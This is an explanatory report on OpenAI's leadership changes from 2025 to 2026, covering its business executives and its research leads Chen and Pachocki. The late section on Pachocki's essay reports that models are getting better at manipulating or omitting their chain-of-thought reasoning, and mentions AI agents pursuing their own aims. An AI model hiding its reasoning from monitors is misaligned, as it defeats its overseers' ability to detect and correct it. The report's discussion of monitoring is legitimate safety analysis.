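# OpenAI's March 2025 leadership changes

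## What OpenAI announced in March 2025, and why

On 24 March 2025 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced changes to three senior jobs. Mark Chen became chief research officer, running the research organisation, and Julia Villagra became chief people officer, in charge of hiring and staff. Brad Lightcap remained chief operating officer (COO), but his job expanded to cover the whole business and its daily operations. The company said the same day that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would focus more on research and products. Jakub Pachocki stayed on as chief scientist, setting long-term research goals. Villagra left in August 2025, The Jerusalem Post reported, and Lightcap was COO until April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

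### OpenAI in March 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. OpenAI (2024) recalls that it then had "no products, no business, and no commercial revenue" and believed good ideas mattered more than large computing clusters. In 2019, however, the company estimated that it would need on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors would not supply that much, so OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control, capped the profits that investors and employees could take from it, and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. It released its first product in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

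OpenAI counted over 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024. Entrepreneur reported 400 million for February 2025, and OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) gave the figure as 500 million at the end of March.

OpenAI believed its legal structure no longer suited its needs. In December 2024 it proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new corporation would run the business, and the non-profit would hold shares in it and do charitable work. OpenAI proposed the change because the large investors it now needed wanted ordinary shares.

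The company was courting such investors when it announced the new jobs. It was in talks to raise as much as $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products*, a Bloomberg News story of the same day. A CNBC story, which NBC Miami ran as *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap's job to include business oversight*, put the valuation at $260 billion. The $40 billion difference matches the new investment, so the two outlets were probably describing the same deal, with and without that money. OpenAI announced the completed round a week later. The $300 billion valuation was almost double the $157 billion of the previous October, as Fortune (2025) noted. The Japanese investor SoftBank put up $30 billion of the total, and about $18 billion was to go to Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank and the software company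 Oracle to build data centres.

### The departures of September 2024

The March announcement also dealt with a gap that Mira Murati had left six months earlier. She had been chief technology officer since May 2022, and the job was broader than its title suggests. Altman (2022) announced her appointment in *OpenAI leadership team update*, writing that she had been leading research, product and partnerships for 18 months and that the title reflected her leadership across all three. She also served as interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, after the board fired Altman and before he returned.

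Murati resigned on 25 September 2024. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced the same day that they were leaving too. OpenAI had been losing senior people all year. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, listed the earlier exits of co-founder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike in May, and of another co-founder, John Schulman, who joined rival Anthropic in August. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was on sabbatical. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, pointed out that the timing was awkward because OpenAI was trying to raise money at a reported $150 billion valuation.

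Altman explained the departures in a note to staff, published in full in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*. He wrote that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably", but that Murati's timing made it sensible to handle everything at once. According to Altman, Murati left suddenly because there is never a good time, a slower exit would have leaked, and she wanted to leave while the company was doing well. Altman wrote the note that day to steady his staff, but the farewell messages are at least consistent with his account. Murati wanted time to explore, McGrew wanted a break, Zoph wanted new opportunities, and none of them mentioned a grievance. Murati later founded a competing start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) covers the return of several of its key employees, including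 Zoph, to OpenAI in January 2026.

Most of Altman's note was about who would hold which role. Chen became senior vice president of research and would lead the research organisation "in partnership with Jakub as Chief Scientist". Altman said this was the long-term plan for McGrew's succession but was happening earlier than expected, and McGrew agreed to stay for two months to help. Joshua Achiam became head of mission alignment, a new post responsible for keeping the company's work and culture true to its mission. (OpenAI broke up his team in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.) Matt Knight received the title of chief information security officer for work he was already doing. The two heads of the Applied team, on the product side, kept their jobs.

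These six people, including Chen and Pachocki, would report to Altman. He did not say whom they had reported to before, but Murati thanked Altman and Brockman in her farewell for trusting her "to lead the technical organization", so the heads of research and product had probably reported to her. If so, Altman had removed a layer of management between himself and them.

He seemed to welcome the change. He wrote that the non-technical side of the organisation had taken up most of his time for the past year or so, and that he looked forward to spending most of it on technical work and products instead. He did not name anyone to take over the non-technical work.

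Brockman returned that November. He told staff that he and Altman were designing a new role for him focused on significant technical challenges, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Co-Founder Returns to Startup After Monthslong Leave* (2024). His return gave OpenAI another senior technical figure, but the company still had no chief technology officer.

### The three appointments

OpenAI announced the changes on 24 March in *Leadership updates* (2025), a short post on its website signed by Altman. He wrote that three leaders were "taking on additional responsibilities" and gave each a paragraph.

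Chen moved from senior vice president to chief research officer, the title McGrew had held. Altman made him responsible for driving scientific progress and pushing the frontier "in capability and safety". Chen would also integrate research tightly with product development, to achieve "faster translation of research into products people love".

Very little of this was new on 24 March. Chen had led the research organisation since September, and NBC Miami noticed that he dated the new title to January on LinkedIn. The Washington Times (2025) called him chief research officer on 3 February, in a story about the launch of OpenAI's "deep research" tool. So did Kantrowitz (2025) in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, an interview published on 27 February, the day GPT-4.5 came out. At most, the March post added an explicit duty to join research to products, which Altman had not mentioned when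 he promoted Chen in September. It is hard to tell from outside whether Chen was already doing that.

Villagra's case is similar, but the dates are less clear. She joined in February 2024 as head of human resources. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, resigned in early May, according to Fast Company Middle East. Villagra's LinkedIn profile said she became chief people officer in June 2024, nine months before Altman announced it. UNLEASH, a human resources publication, reported that she served as vice president of people in between and became chief people officer only in March 2025. Villagra may have taken over Yoon's work in the early summer of 2024 and received the higher title later, which would reconcile the two accounts. Altman's wording, that she "has assumed" the role, fits either version. Her duties were to enable the company to keep growing around the world and to keep it the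 "top destination for people who want to build AGI".

Unlike the others, Lightcap kept his title, but his duties grew. He joined OpenAI as chief financial officer in 2018. When he became COO in 2022, Altman credited him with overseeing finance, legal affairs, staff and operations, and asked him to work with the product teams on business and commercial strategy. In the much broader 2025 description, he would oversee "business and day-to-day operations" and lead what Altman called global deployment, meaning business strategy, key partnerships, infrastructure and "operational excellence". BNN Bloomberg reported that the job also included international expansion and the partnerships with Microsoft and Apple.

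Murati had overseen partnerships in 2022, so on paper Lightcap had taken over part of her old job, though he may have done so before the announcement. In his farewell message of August 2026, quoted by Fortune, he wrote that he had created the "first versions" of several teams, including partnerships. Nothing in his 2022 duties corresponded to infrastructure. Altman did not define the word, but it was a significant responsibility at a company about to put some $18 billion into data centres. Of the three promotions, Lightcap's seems the most likely to have changed who did what, though part of it probably described work he was already doing.

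### The reasons given, and other people's readings

Altman gave growth as the reason. OpenAI's core was still frontier research, he wrote, but the company now also delivered products to hundreds of millions of people. He argued that the two support each other, because real-world use "helps make our research better" and starts to deliver the benefits that the company's mission promises. The appointments follow from this argument. If products feed research, the head of research should be close to the product teams, and the company needs someone to run the business that distributes the products and someone to hire for all of it.

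This explains why a large company needs such jobs, but not why OpenAI made the changes when it did. Altman did not present any of the moves as a response to the September departures. That link is an easy inference, and *All about global growth*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, attributed the wider responsibilities partly to people having left.

BNN Bloomberg reported that the moves "signal that Altman wants to push ahead with cutting-edge AI research" to support powerful new products, and that the larger leadership team reflected the growth in OpenAI's headcount, valuation and ambitions since Altman's brief removal in 2023. The reporter's interpretation is close to OpenAI's own explanation but goes further on motive, emphasising what Altman wants, whereas Altman had written about the company's size.

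Other outlets concentrated on Lightcap. NBC Miami described Altman as handing over a public-facing position while pressure on the company increased. In *What an expanded mandate means for OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap*, published in Fortune's technology newsletter, Nusca (2025) called the new duties "CEO stuff" and wondered whether Lightcap might be the next chief executive, though the only evidence for this was the list of duties. Nusca more aptly compared the arrangement to those at other technology companies, where a founder with large ideas often relies on a deputy to run things, as Mark Zuckerberg did on Sheryl Sandberg at Facebook.

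Neither Altman's post nor the Bloomberg story tied the appointments to the funding round, and the closeness of the dates is weak evidence by itself. The round remains a possible explanation because a company seeking $40 billion has good reason to show investors that a named person is running the business.

### What Altman left out of the post

Altman's post did not mention Pachocki, so anyone who read only the post would have thought Chen led research alone. Six months earlier, Altman had described the two as partners. The omission is not a sign of demotion, because Pachocki's job had not changed and the post was about people taking on additional responsibilities.

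Altman did not mention the vacant chief technology officer post either. The company told BNN Bloomberg that it did not plan to hire a replacement for Murati. By then, other people were responsible for most of the work that had come with her title in 2022. Chen and Pachocki led research, the heads of the Applied team ran product, and Lightcap handled partnerships. Altman had taken over coordinating the technical side.

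OpenAI revived the CTO title in September 2025, in a narrower form. *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced that Raji, the founder of Statsig, a software-testing firm OpenAI was buying, would lead engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Raji was to report to Fidji Simo, who by then headed Applications, a new group of product and business teams. Unlike Murati's job, Raji's did not include research.

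The largest omission was the change in Altman's own work. The company told BNN Bloomberg that he would now focus more on guiding research and products; heise online attributed the statement to Altman personally. He had told his staff much the same in September. Perhaps he had not managed it in the meantime. The intervening months had brought the restructuring plan, the funding talks and the launch of Stargate, all the kind of work he had hoped to do less of. Or perhaps he had managed it, and the company was only describing in public how he already spent his days. The public statements do not show which is true. In March, unlike in September, Altman named Lightcap to run the business while he attended to the technology.

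## How the running of the business was divided: Altman, Lightcap and Villagra

In March, Lightcap took on the business and its day-to-day operations, and Altman kept the final say and responsibility for the technical side. The two had worked together for nine years, first at the start-up incubator Y Combinator and then at OpenAI.

Lightcap had risen through the administrative side of what he has called a "sleepy nonprofit". Since he became COO in 2022, his job had grown in some ways and shrunk in others. By March 2025 he no longer directly ran finance, which Sarah Friar led as chief financial officer, or human resources, which Villagra ran.

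Nusca's phrase "CEO stuff" fairly describes Lightcap's new workload. But Lightcap did not control the products, which made it hard to run the business as a chief executive would, and Altman could overrule him. Nusca thought the arrangement benefited Altman because a better-known COO could "take bullets for his boss", for instance at a congressional hearing. Lightcap does not seem to have become that prominent. In August 2026, The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* still described Altman as the company's most public face.

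### The objection that Altman was spread too thin

After the departures of September 2024, management scholars reasonably objected that Altman had taken on too much. He had just begun supervising the company's technical leaders directly, and he had not named anyone to take over the non-technical work.

The March changes partly addressed this objection, because Altman now had a named deputy for the business. But they brought in nobody new, so his workload would fall only if he handed over decisions he had been making himself. He also kept both research and products, either of which could be a full-time job.

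Six weeks later Altman made an argument close to the scholars' when he explained why he had hired another chief executive. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published on 7 May, he wrote that the research laboratory had also become a global product company and an infrastructure company, and would operate one of the largest non-profits. He added that each of these "could be its own large company".

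### Simo and the creation of Applications

The new executive was Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and had sat on OpenAI's board for a year. She would become CEO of Applications later in 2025 and report to Altman. He announced the hire a few weeks earlier than he had hoped because the news leaked. Companies rarely hire another firm's sitting chief executive quickly, so Altman may well have been considering hiring her when he expanded Lightcap's job in March.

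Simo's responsibilities were largely those Lightcap had just received. In March, Altman had asked Lightcap to lead global deployment "to maximize the impact of our research". In May, he wrote that Applications would unite the teams already "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* that Applications also included the products. Simo would therefore have control that Lightcap never had, over both what OpenAI sold and how it sold it.

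Simo's background helps explain the choice. She had spent a decade at Facebook and headed its main app from 2019 to 2021. Lightcap, whose experience was in finance and deals, had never run a consumer product of that size. Axios' *OpenAI names Instacart's Fidji Simo to run business side* (2025) took the appointment as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to compete with Google and Meta for advertising.

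In March, Altman had said he would concentrate on research and products, but now he would concentrate on research, computing power and the safety teams. He wrote that he would still oversee all parts of the company and stay "closely involved with key company decisions".

The division of responsibility is least clear for infrastructure. Altman listed it among Lightcap's responsibilities in March, but wrote in May that the computing teams would "continue" to report directly to him. Perhaps Lightcap handled the contracts while Altman supervised the engineers, or the March description was imprecise. Either way, Lightcap did not lead this work for long. By November 2025, Fortune (2025) was calling Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, its "builder-in-chief" and describing how he put together deals for data centres and the energy to run them.

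### Whom Lightcap reported to

Altman did not mention Lightcap in the May message, so it was unclear whether the COO would report to him or to Simo. The reporting lines became known in August, around the time Simo started work. *OpenAI leadership reshuffle* (2025), a summary of reporting by The Verge, listed Lightcap among the executives she would oversee, along with Friar and the chief product officer, Kevin Weil. Altman's direct reports would include Brockman, Chen, Pachocki, and the heads of consumer hardware and of safety.

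Later events support this account. When Lightcap changed jobs in April 2026, Simo told the staff, and reporters treated his direct line to Altman as part of the change. However, Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, wrote that he "still reported" to Altman in the new job, which implies that he had done so all along. Lightcap most likely reported to Altman until Simo arrived, then to Simo, and then to Altman again. If so, he reported directly to Altman for about the first five months of the wider job.

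The new layer should have given Altman the time that the scholars thought he lacked, but he seems to have filled some of it quickly. According to the same summary, he was turning to large computing projects and brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine. He had also co-founded a brain-computer interface start-up outside OpenAI with Alex Blania, the head of the Worldcoin identity project. Simo's arrival relieved Altman of much of the business, but he may still have too much to do now that he has a second company.

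### Villagra's five months as chief people officer

Villagra, the third executive in the March announcement, was the first to leave. Her last day was 22 August 2025, almost five months after Altman announced her promotion. Part of her job was to attract people who want to build AGI, and that had become harder over the summer. Digital Watch's *Senior OpenAI executive Julia Villagra departs amid talent war* described fierce competition with Meta, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI HR Chief Julia Villagra to Exit the Company* (2025) noted that she was leaving a key role while the whole industry was scrambling for talent.

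Villagra told colleagues in an internal message that she wanted to pursue a passion she had developed at OpenAI, using "art, music, and storytelling" to help people understand the transition to AGI. Her reason is unusual, and specific enough to be believable. Neither outlet reported that she left because of that competition.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, temporarily took over Villagra's duties, and Simo, the head of Applications, was to hire a permanent successor, according to DealStreetAsia's *OpenAI says its chief people officer Julia Villagra will depart*, a Reuters story. Altman had announced Villagra's promotion himself in March, but by August he was letting Simo choose her replacement. Human resources had evidently joined the "traditional" company functions that he wanted Simo to run.

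### The end of Lightcap's time as COO

Simo's arrangement lasted until April 2026, when she took medical leave after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic disorder that affects the heart rate on standing. She expected to be away for several weeks. In a memo to staff, which Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* covered, she wrote that she had postponed tests and treatments since joining so as not to miss a day of work.

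In the same memo, Simo moved Lightcap from COO to a role leading special projects and reporting directly to Altman. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) named a joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses as one of his main tasks. The venture had a reported valuation of $10 billion before new investment, and the many companies that private equity firms own were all possible customers. Simo presented the move as suited to his skills, calling him "our go-to for complex deals and investments".

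Lightcap's new job was nevertheless much smaller. He had run the whole company day to day, and now had one large deal and whatever else Altman gave him. OpenAI did not appoint another COO. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer and a former head of Slack, took on most of Lightcap's duties in addition to her own. Kwon took over OpenAI's work with governments. While Simo was away, Dresser, Kwon and Friar would jointly oversee business and operations, and Brockman would run the product organisation.

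Three people were now doing work that Altman had given to Lightcap alone in March 2025. Friar's position was already uncomfortable. Peers wrote that month, in *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera*, that Altman had shut her out of some key meetings and made her report to one of his subordinates. This was presumably Simo, since Friar was on the August list of executives under her. The Information had also reported that Friar doubted whether OpenAI was ready to go public and could support its server spending commitments. Peers thought she and Altman could hardly present the company to investors together, and expected a management shake-up before any listing.

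### Brockman's larger role

Brockman gained the most from the changes that followed, though most of the commercial side was new to him. He was mainly training the company's AI systems when Altman made him president in 2022, a job that combined programming with company strategy. In July 2026 he told reporters that he had spent the previous year on computing power and carrying out the work on models, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

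Brockman's temporary control of products became permanent in May 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* reported that he had combined ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface for outside developers in a single organisation. On 9 July Simo announced that she would not return to her old job. Her illness had worsened during her leave, and she became a part-time adviser (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*). She had held the post for about eleven months, the last three of them on leave.

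OpenAI did not plan to replace Simo, according to a CNBC report cited in PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). CNBC called Brockman the company's new second-in-command. Bloomberg, citing a memo from Simo, reported that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would divide her responsibilities. Dresser, who had taken on most of Lightcap's work three months earlier, was not among them.

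Lightcap and Dresser both left in August. Lightcap announced on 11 August that he would "start something new" and would stay for a few more weeks. He did not describe the venture, but said he had been thinking about problems that might stand in the way of AGI. Dresser followed within days, after only eight months in the job. Her successor was Dali Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures*, described Rajic as taking over the sales organisation, a narrower job than the one Lightcap had held as COO.

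### Strategy or instability

OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, probably in 2027, so investors had reason to ask what the departures meant. People close to the company told Axios that strategy drove the changes and that Brockman, "a founder in founder mode", was building a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One source called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post based largely on The Verge's reporting, also saw a deliberate reassignment of duties. He argued that cutting management layers and high salaries is normal before a listing, but that so many exits in so short a time were unusual.

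Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) described a months-long exodus while OpenAI was fighting the perception that it had fallen behind Anthropic. The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new* acknowledged that some of the exits had harmless explanations, two of them medical, but still described "near-total turnover of a leadership bench" in about four months.

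The strategic explanation fits Dresser best. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* later reported that Brockman himself called her in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending, so her departure was plainly the company's decision. The explanation does not fit Simo, who left because she was ill. It is less clear whether it fits Lightcap. He said he left to pursue an idea, but he had lost the COO post four months earlier and has not said whether he wanted to give it up. Forlini noted that he had probably also made a lot of money when OpenAI recently bought back shares from employees, which would have made leaving easier.

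Brockman seems to have had a plan for the vacancies, but he can hardly have planned all of them, since the sequence began with a medical leave. The changes were still disruptive. Lightcap, Dresser and Rajic were each responsible for sales within a little over four months, and large customers and new investors tend to notice that. Brockman dismissed the concern in a CNBC interview that Parekh quoted, saying "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant". Both had been at OpenAI from the beginning, except for a few days in 2023, when the board removed Altman and Brockman resigned in protest, and Brockman's sabbatical the following year.

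### Who runs operations in late 2026

By late August 2026 Brockman was running OpenAI day to day. According to Parekh's summary, he answered only to Altman and, besides products, had taken charge of a division called "scaling", which covered nearly all of the commercial operation. Rajic led sales, while Friar and Kwon remained in charge of finance and strategy. OpenAI does not appear to have named a new COO.

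Brockman's responsibilities kept growing in the autumn. In November OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer, starting in early December. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* that she would answer to Brockman. The company had lacked a permanent head of communications since January, and Hazelbaker had turned the job down in the spring. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* that Brockman had also been the one to say OpenAI should be ready for a listing in 2027.

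OpenAI's data-centre chief left around the start of September, after the company had split most of his job among three executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

Nusca's label from March 2025, "CEO stuff", now fits Brockman's duties better than it ever fit Lightcap's. Brockman is in charge of both the business and the products, and only Altman is above him. Lightcap ran the business without controlling the products, and within months he had a new manager.

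## Who leads research: Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki

OpenAI's research leaders have changed far less than its business leaders. Chen and Pachocki have led research together since September 2024, and both appear to still hold their posts in late 2026. Chen gave an interview as chief research officer in June, and Pachocki signed an essay as chief scientist in September. There have been no reports of either leaving since.

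Their titles suggest a simple division between long-term direction and daily management, but their own descriptions are less tidy.

### Their careers

Chen studied mathematics and computer science at MIT, then worked for five or six years at a hedge fund and a high-frequency trading firm. In an interview on Arm's podcast *Tech Unheard* (Episode 7), he recalled tiring of competing with the same people to be slightly faster. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Chen began teaching himself AI by training a network to play Atari games. He joined OpenAI in 2018.

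One of Chen's first projects at OpenAI, Image GPT, showed that a text model could generate pictures if it used pixels as its vocabulary. He later led the teams that created the image generator DALL-E and added image recognition to GPT-4, and he led development of the original Codex, a model that writes code. By 2023 he was head of frontiers research, which included reasoning, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Mark Chen*.

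Pachocki joined OpenAI in early 2017, with a doctorate and a record in programming contests. When he succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024, OpenAI credited him with leading the development of GPT-4. He also helped develop its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls that the first results to convince him of this approach came in mid-2023, from a project called RLSlow.

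That work led to o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. Chen gives Pachocki and Sutskever much of the credit. In a Latent Space interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he said that colleagues had asked why they should try something new when the existing training methods worked.

### How they share the work

Chen describes his job as working out the research organisation's priorities and being accountable for carrying them out. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he said that he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months and rank them. The ranking determines how much computing power each project gets. He said the hardest decisions are those that require him to tell people that OpenAI cannot fund their project for now.

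Chen and Pachocki set priorities together, and Chen is responsible for the results. By June 2026 he was giving large blocks of computing power to three to five big bets from each research group, and setting aside a pool that managers could allocate as they liked. The groups cover pre-training, which gives models broad knowledge; reinforcement learning, which rewards success to teach them to reason; and alignment combined with later training.

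Pachocki has a say in the budget too. In a spring 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he described a rule that reserves a large share of OpenAI's computing power for the methods the company expects to improve most with scale, even when smaller projects could use it sooner. This is the kind of long-term choice a chief scientist would make, but it also leaves Chen less computing power to allocate.

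Chen seems to do more of the people management. He told Core Memory that Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire, and Chen responded by delivering soup to Meta's researchers. It is unclear from outside OpenAI which research managers report to Chen and which, if any, report to Pachocki.

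It is also unclear who decides when Chen and Pachocki disagree. Chen says they "jointly manage" research, and both were on the August 2025 list of Altman's direct reports, so Altman presumably makes the final decision.

Pachocki can win arguments about products. Before the o1 preview, OpenAI discussed internally whether to show users the model's chain of thought, and he felt strongly that the company should hide it. He argued that if customers could read the reasoning, OpenAI would eventually have to train it to be helpful and harmless, and it would no longer show what the model was really doing. OpenAI hid it, partly for this reason and partly to stop competitors from copying the model.

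### Joining research to products

In March 2025 Altman asked Chen to integrate research and product development tightly. GPT-5, released that August, is a good example of what this involves. Until then, OpenAI's users had to choose between models that answered at once and models that reasoned at length. To remove that choice, researchers had to work out how much thinking each question needed, as Chen and Pachocki explained in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), an interview with the venture capital firm a16z.

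The coding tool Codex raised similar problems. Its team adapted the reasoning models to messy real-world code and to how long programmers were willing to wait, because earlier versions had spent too much time on easy problems and too little on hard ones. This work is difficult to classify as research or product development, which is a good reason to have someone responsible for both.

Altman argued for integration on the grounds that real-world use improves research. Chen has made a more specific version of this argument. He told Latent Space that AI developers face an "evals crisis" because the best models get nearly everything right on the well-known tests. Once a model is in wide use, however, OpenAI can see how long a task it can handle in mathematics or software before it fails. This evidence is useful, though it will tend to cover what customers already do.

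The danger is that release dates and competitors start to determine what researchers work on. A few days after Google released Gemini 3, Chen said a company can always put out a small update that puts it ahead for a few weeks, but that this is no way to do research over the long term. He also said that OpenAI spends more computing power on exploratory research than on training the models themselves. That would be a substantial protection, but outsiders cannot check his claim.

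OpenAI's turn towards coding products in 2026 tested the arrangement. In the interview that The Transcript Desk transcribed, the host asked Pachocki about Anthropic's success with coding tools. Pachocki answered that OpenAI had worked on coding products but had treated them as secondary, which did not reflect its researchers' priorities. He said most of the researchers had been working on future systems, and their work had "increasingly decoupled from our short-term product strategies". OpenAI was now refocusing its products, he said, to deploy what the researchers had built.

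If Pachocki is right, the tight integration that Altman had requested a year earlier had mostly not happened, and OpenAI was slow to sell a capability it already had. But this explanation is convenient for a head of research, since it attributes the delay to the product side. OpenAI had also not ignored coding. It had released a version of GPT-5 for Codex the previous September.

The researchers changed direction as well. Pachocki said that mathematics problems had long been their main measure of progress, but that they were now "very focused" on making the next models useful in the real world. He said this was because models had become good enough to affect the economy and speed up research itself, so the quality of the current model mattered more. Competition from Anthropic could also explain the change. Chen insisted in June that the overall research plan had stayed stable and that only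 details such as the order of work and the resources for each part had changed, though these are the details that commercial pressure would be expected to affect.

Since May 2026 Brockman has controlled the products, so Chen now needs his cooperation to do this part of the job.

### The automated researcher

Chen and Pachocki's main research goal is to automate research, including their own. They told a16z in September 2025 that they wanted a system that could discover new ideas, and estimated that their models could reason for roughly one to five hours at the time. In a livestream the following month, Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for a full automated AI researcher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

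Pachocki distinguishes an intern from a full researcher by how long the system can work alone and how precise its instructions must be. An intern can test a specific idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation in a different way. A full researcher could act on an instruction as vague as "Go solve alignment."

OpenAI has put this goal ahead of other work. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but did not prioritise this because automating AI and alignment research was more urgent. Even so, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported, OpenAI revealed two days later that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

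OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first deadline. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI defines an intern as one that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June it had used less agent time than human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

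Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. eWeek was more careful, noting that the number indicates how much work researchers hand over but doesn't show how many of them the agents could replace. OpenAI also reported that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, which is better evidence of a real effect.

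OpenAI acknowledged that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that agents did very little high-level planning. This fits the modest definition of an intern, though OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged the result. The 2028 target is much harder because it requires the planning that people still do.

### Pachocki's essay, "An Alien Mind"

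Pachocki published his essay on the same day as these figures. He argues that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. They repeat a simple optimisation step with huge computing power, then study the result by experiment. They therefore cannot assume that a model shares human values, or that it will apply the values it learned in training to new situations. Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise in this way, at least without help from more powerful AI.

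Instead, developers have to watch what their models do. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the chain of thought, which it tries not to train directly so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki warns that this method is becoming less reliable. Reasoning now blends with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

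He expects AI systems to take over more and more of their own development, which is known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI is working towards this because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this does not make a great acceleration the right choice for researchers collectively. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against hackers and against AI agents that pursue their own aims.

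Pachocki nevertheless concludes that no lab can responsibly continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed".

Kahn called part of this circular, since Pachocki's answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. That seems a little unfair, because someone can want AI for defence and still want everyone to build it more slowly. But Pachocki never explains how much speed the need for defence would justify, so it is hard to know when he thinks OpenAI should slow down.

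The more obvious criticism is that he announced no pause, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model. The Next Web remarked that the case for a slowdown had "arrived with the numbers against it". It also noted that in August, when OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased use by other models made up for about 85% of that drop, so the total barely fell.

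The timing may have an innocent explanation. In *An Alien Mind*, a response with the same main title, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called the essay an excellent warning. He thought Pachocki had rushed it out because details of changes to Astra's architecture had leaked, and Pachocki wanted to prevent misunderstandings that might lead other companies to care less about monitoring. This does not explain why Pachocki announced no pause. He could reply that a pause by one company achieves little while the others continue. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it fits poorly with his hope for voluntary slowdowns, because some company has to go first.

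The New York legislator Alex Bores raised a different problem, Axios reported: OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts, while Pachocki was now recommending outside auditors. Pachocki does not run lobbying, but Altman, who oversees both lobbying and research, reposted the essay and called it important.

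## Who answers for safety work

In his post of 24 March 2025, Altman asked Chen to push the frontier in safety as well as capability. He did not mention any safety teams or say whom they reported to. BNN Bloomberg nevertheless expected Chen to play a key role in weighing safety against new software releases.

Chen may have answered for some safety work, but he did not control OpenAI's main safety organisation, Safety Systems. Johannes Heidecke led that group, which works on the safety of the company's models and their release. In the message about Simo's appointment that OpenAI published on 7 May, Altman wrote that Safety Systems would "continue to report directly to me", so Heidecke very probably answered to Altman in March too. Altman had given Chen a stated duty to advance safety, but neither the March post nor the May message suggests that he moved any safety team under him.

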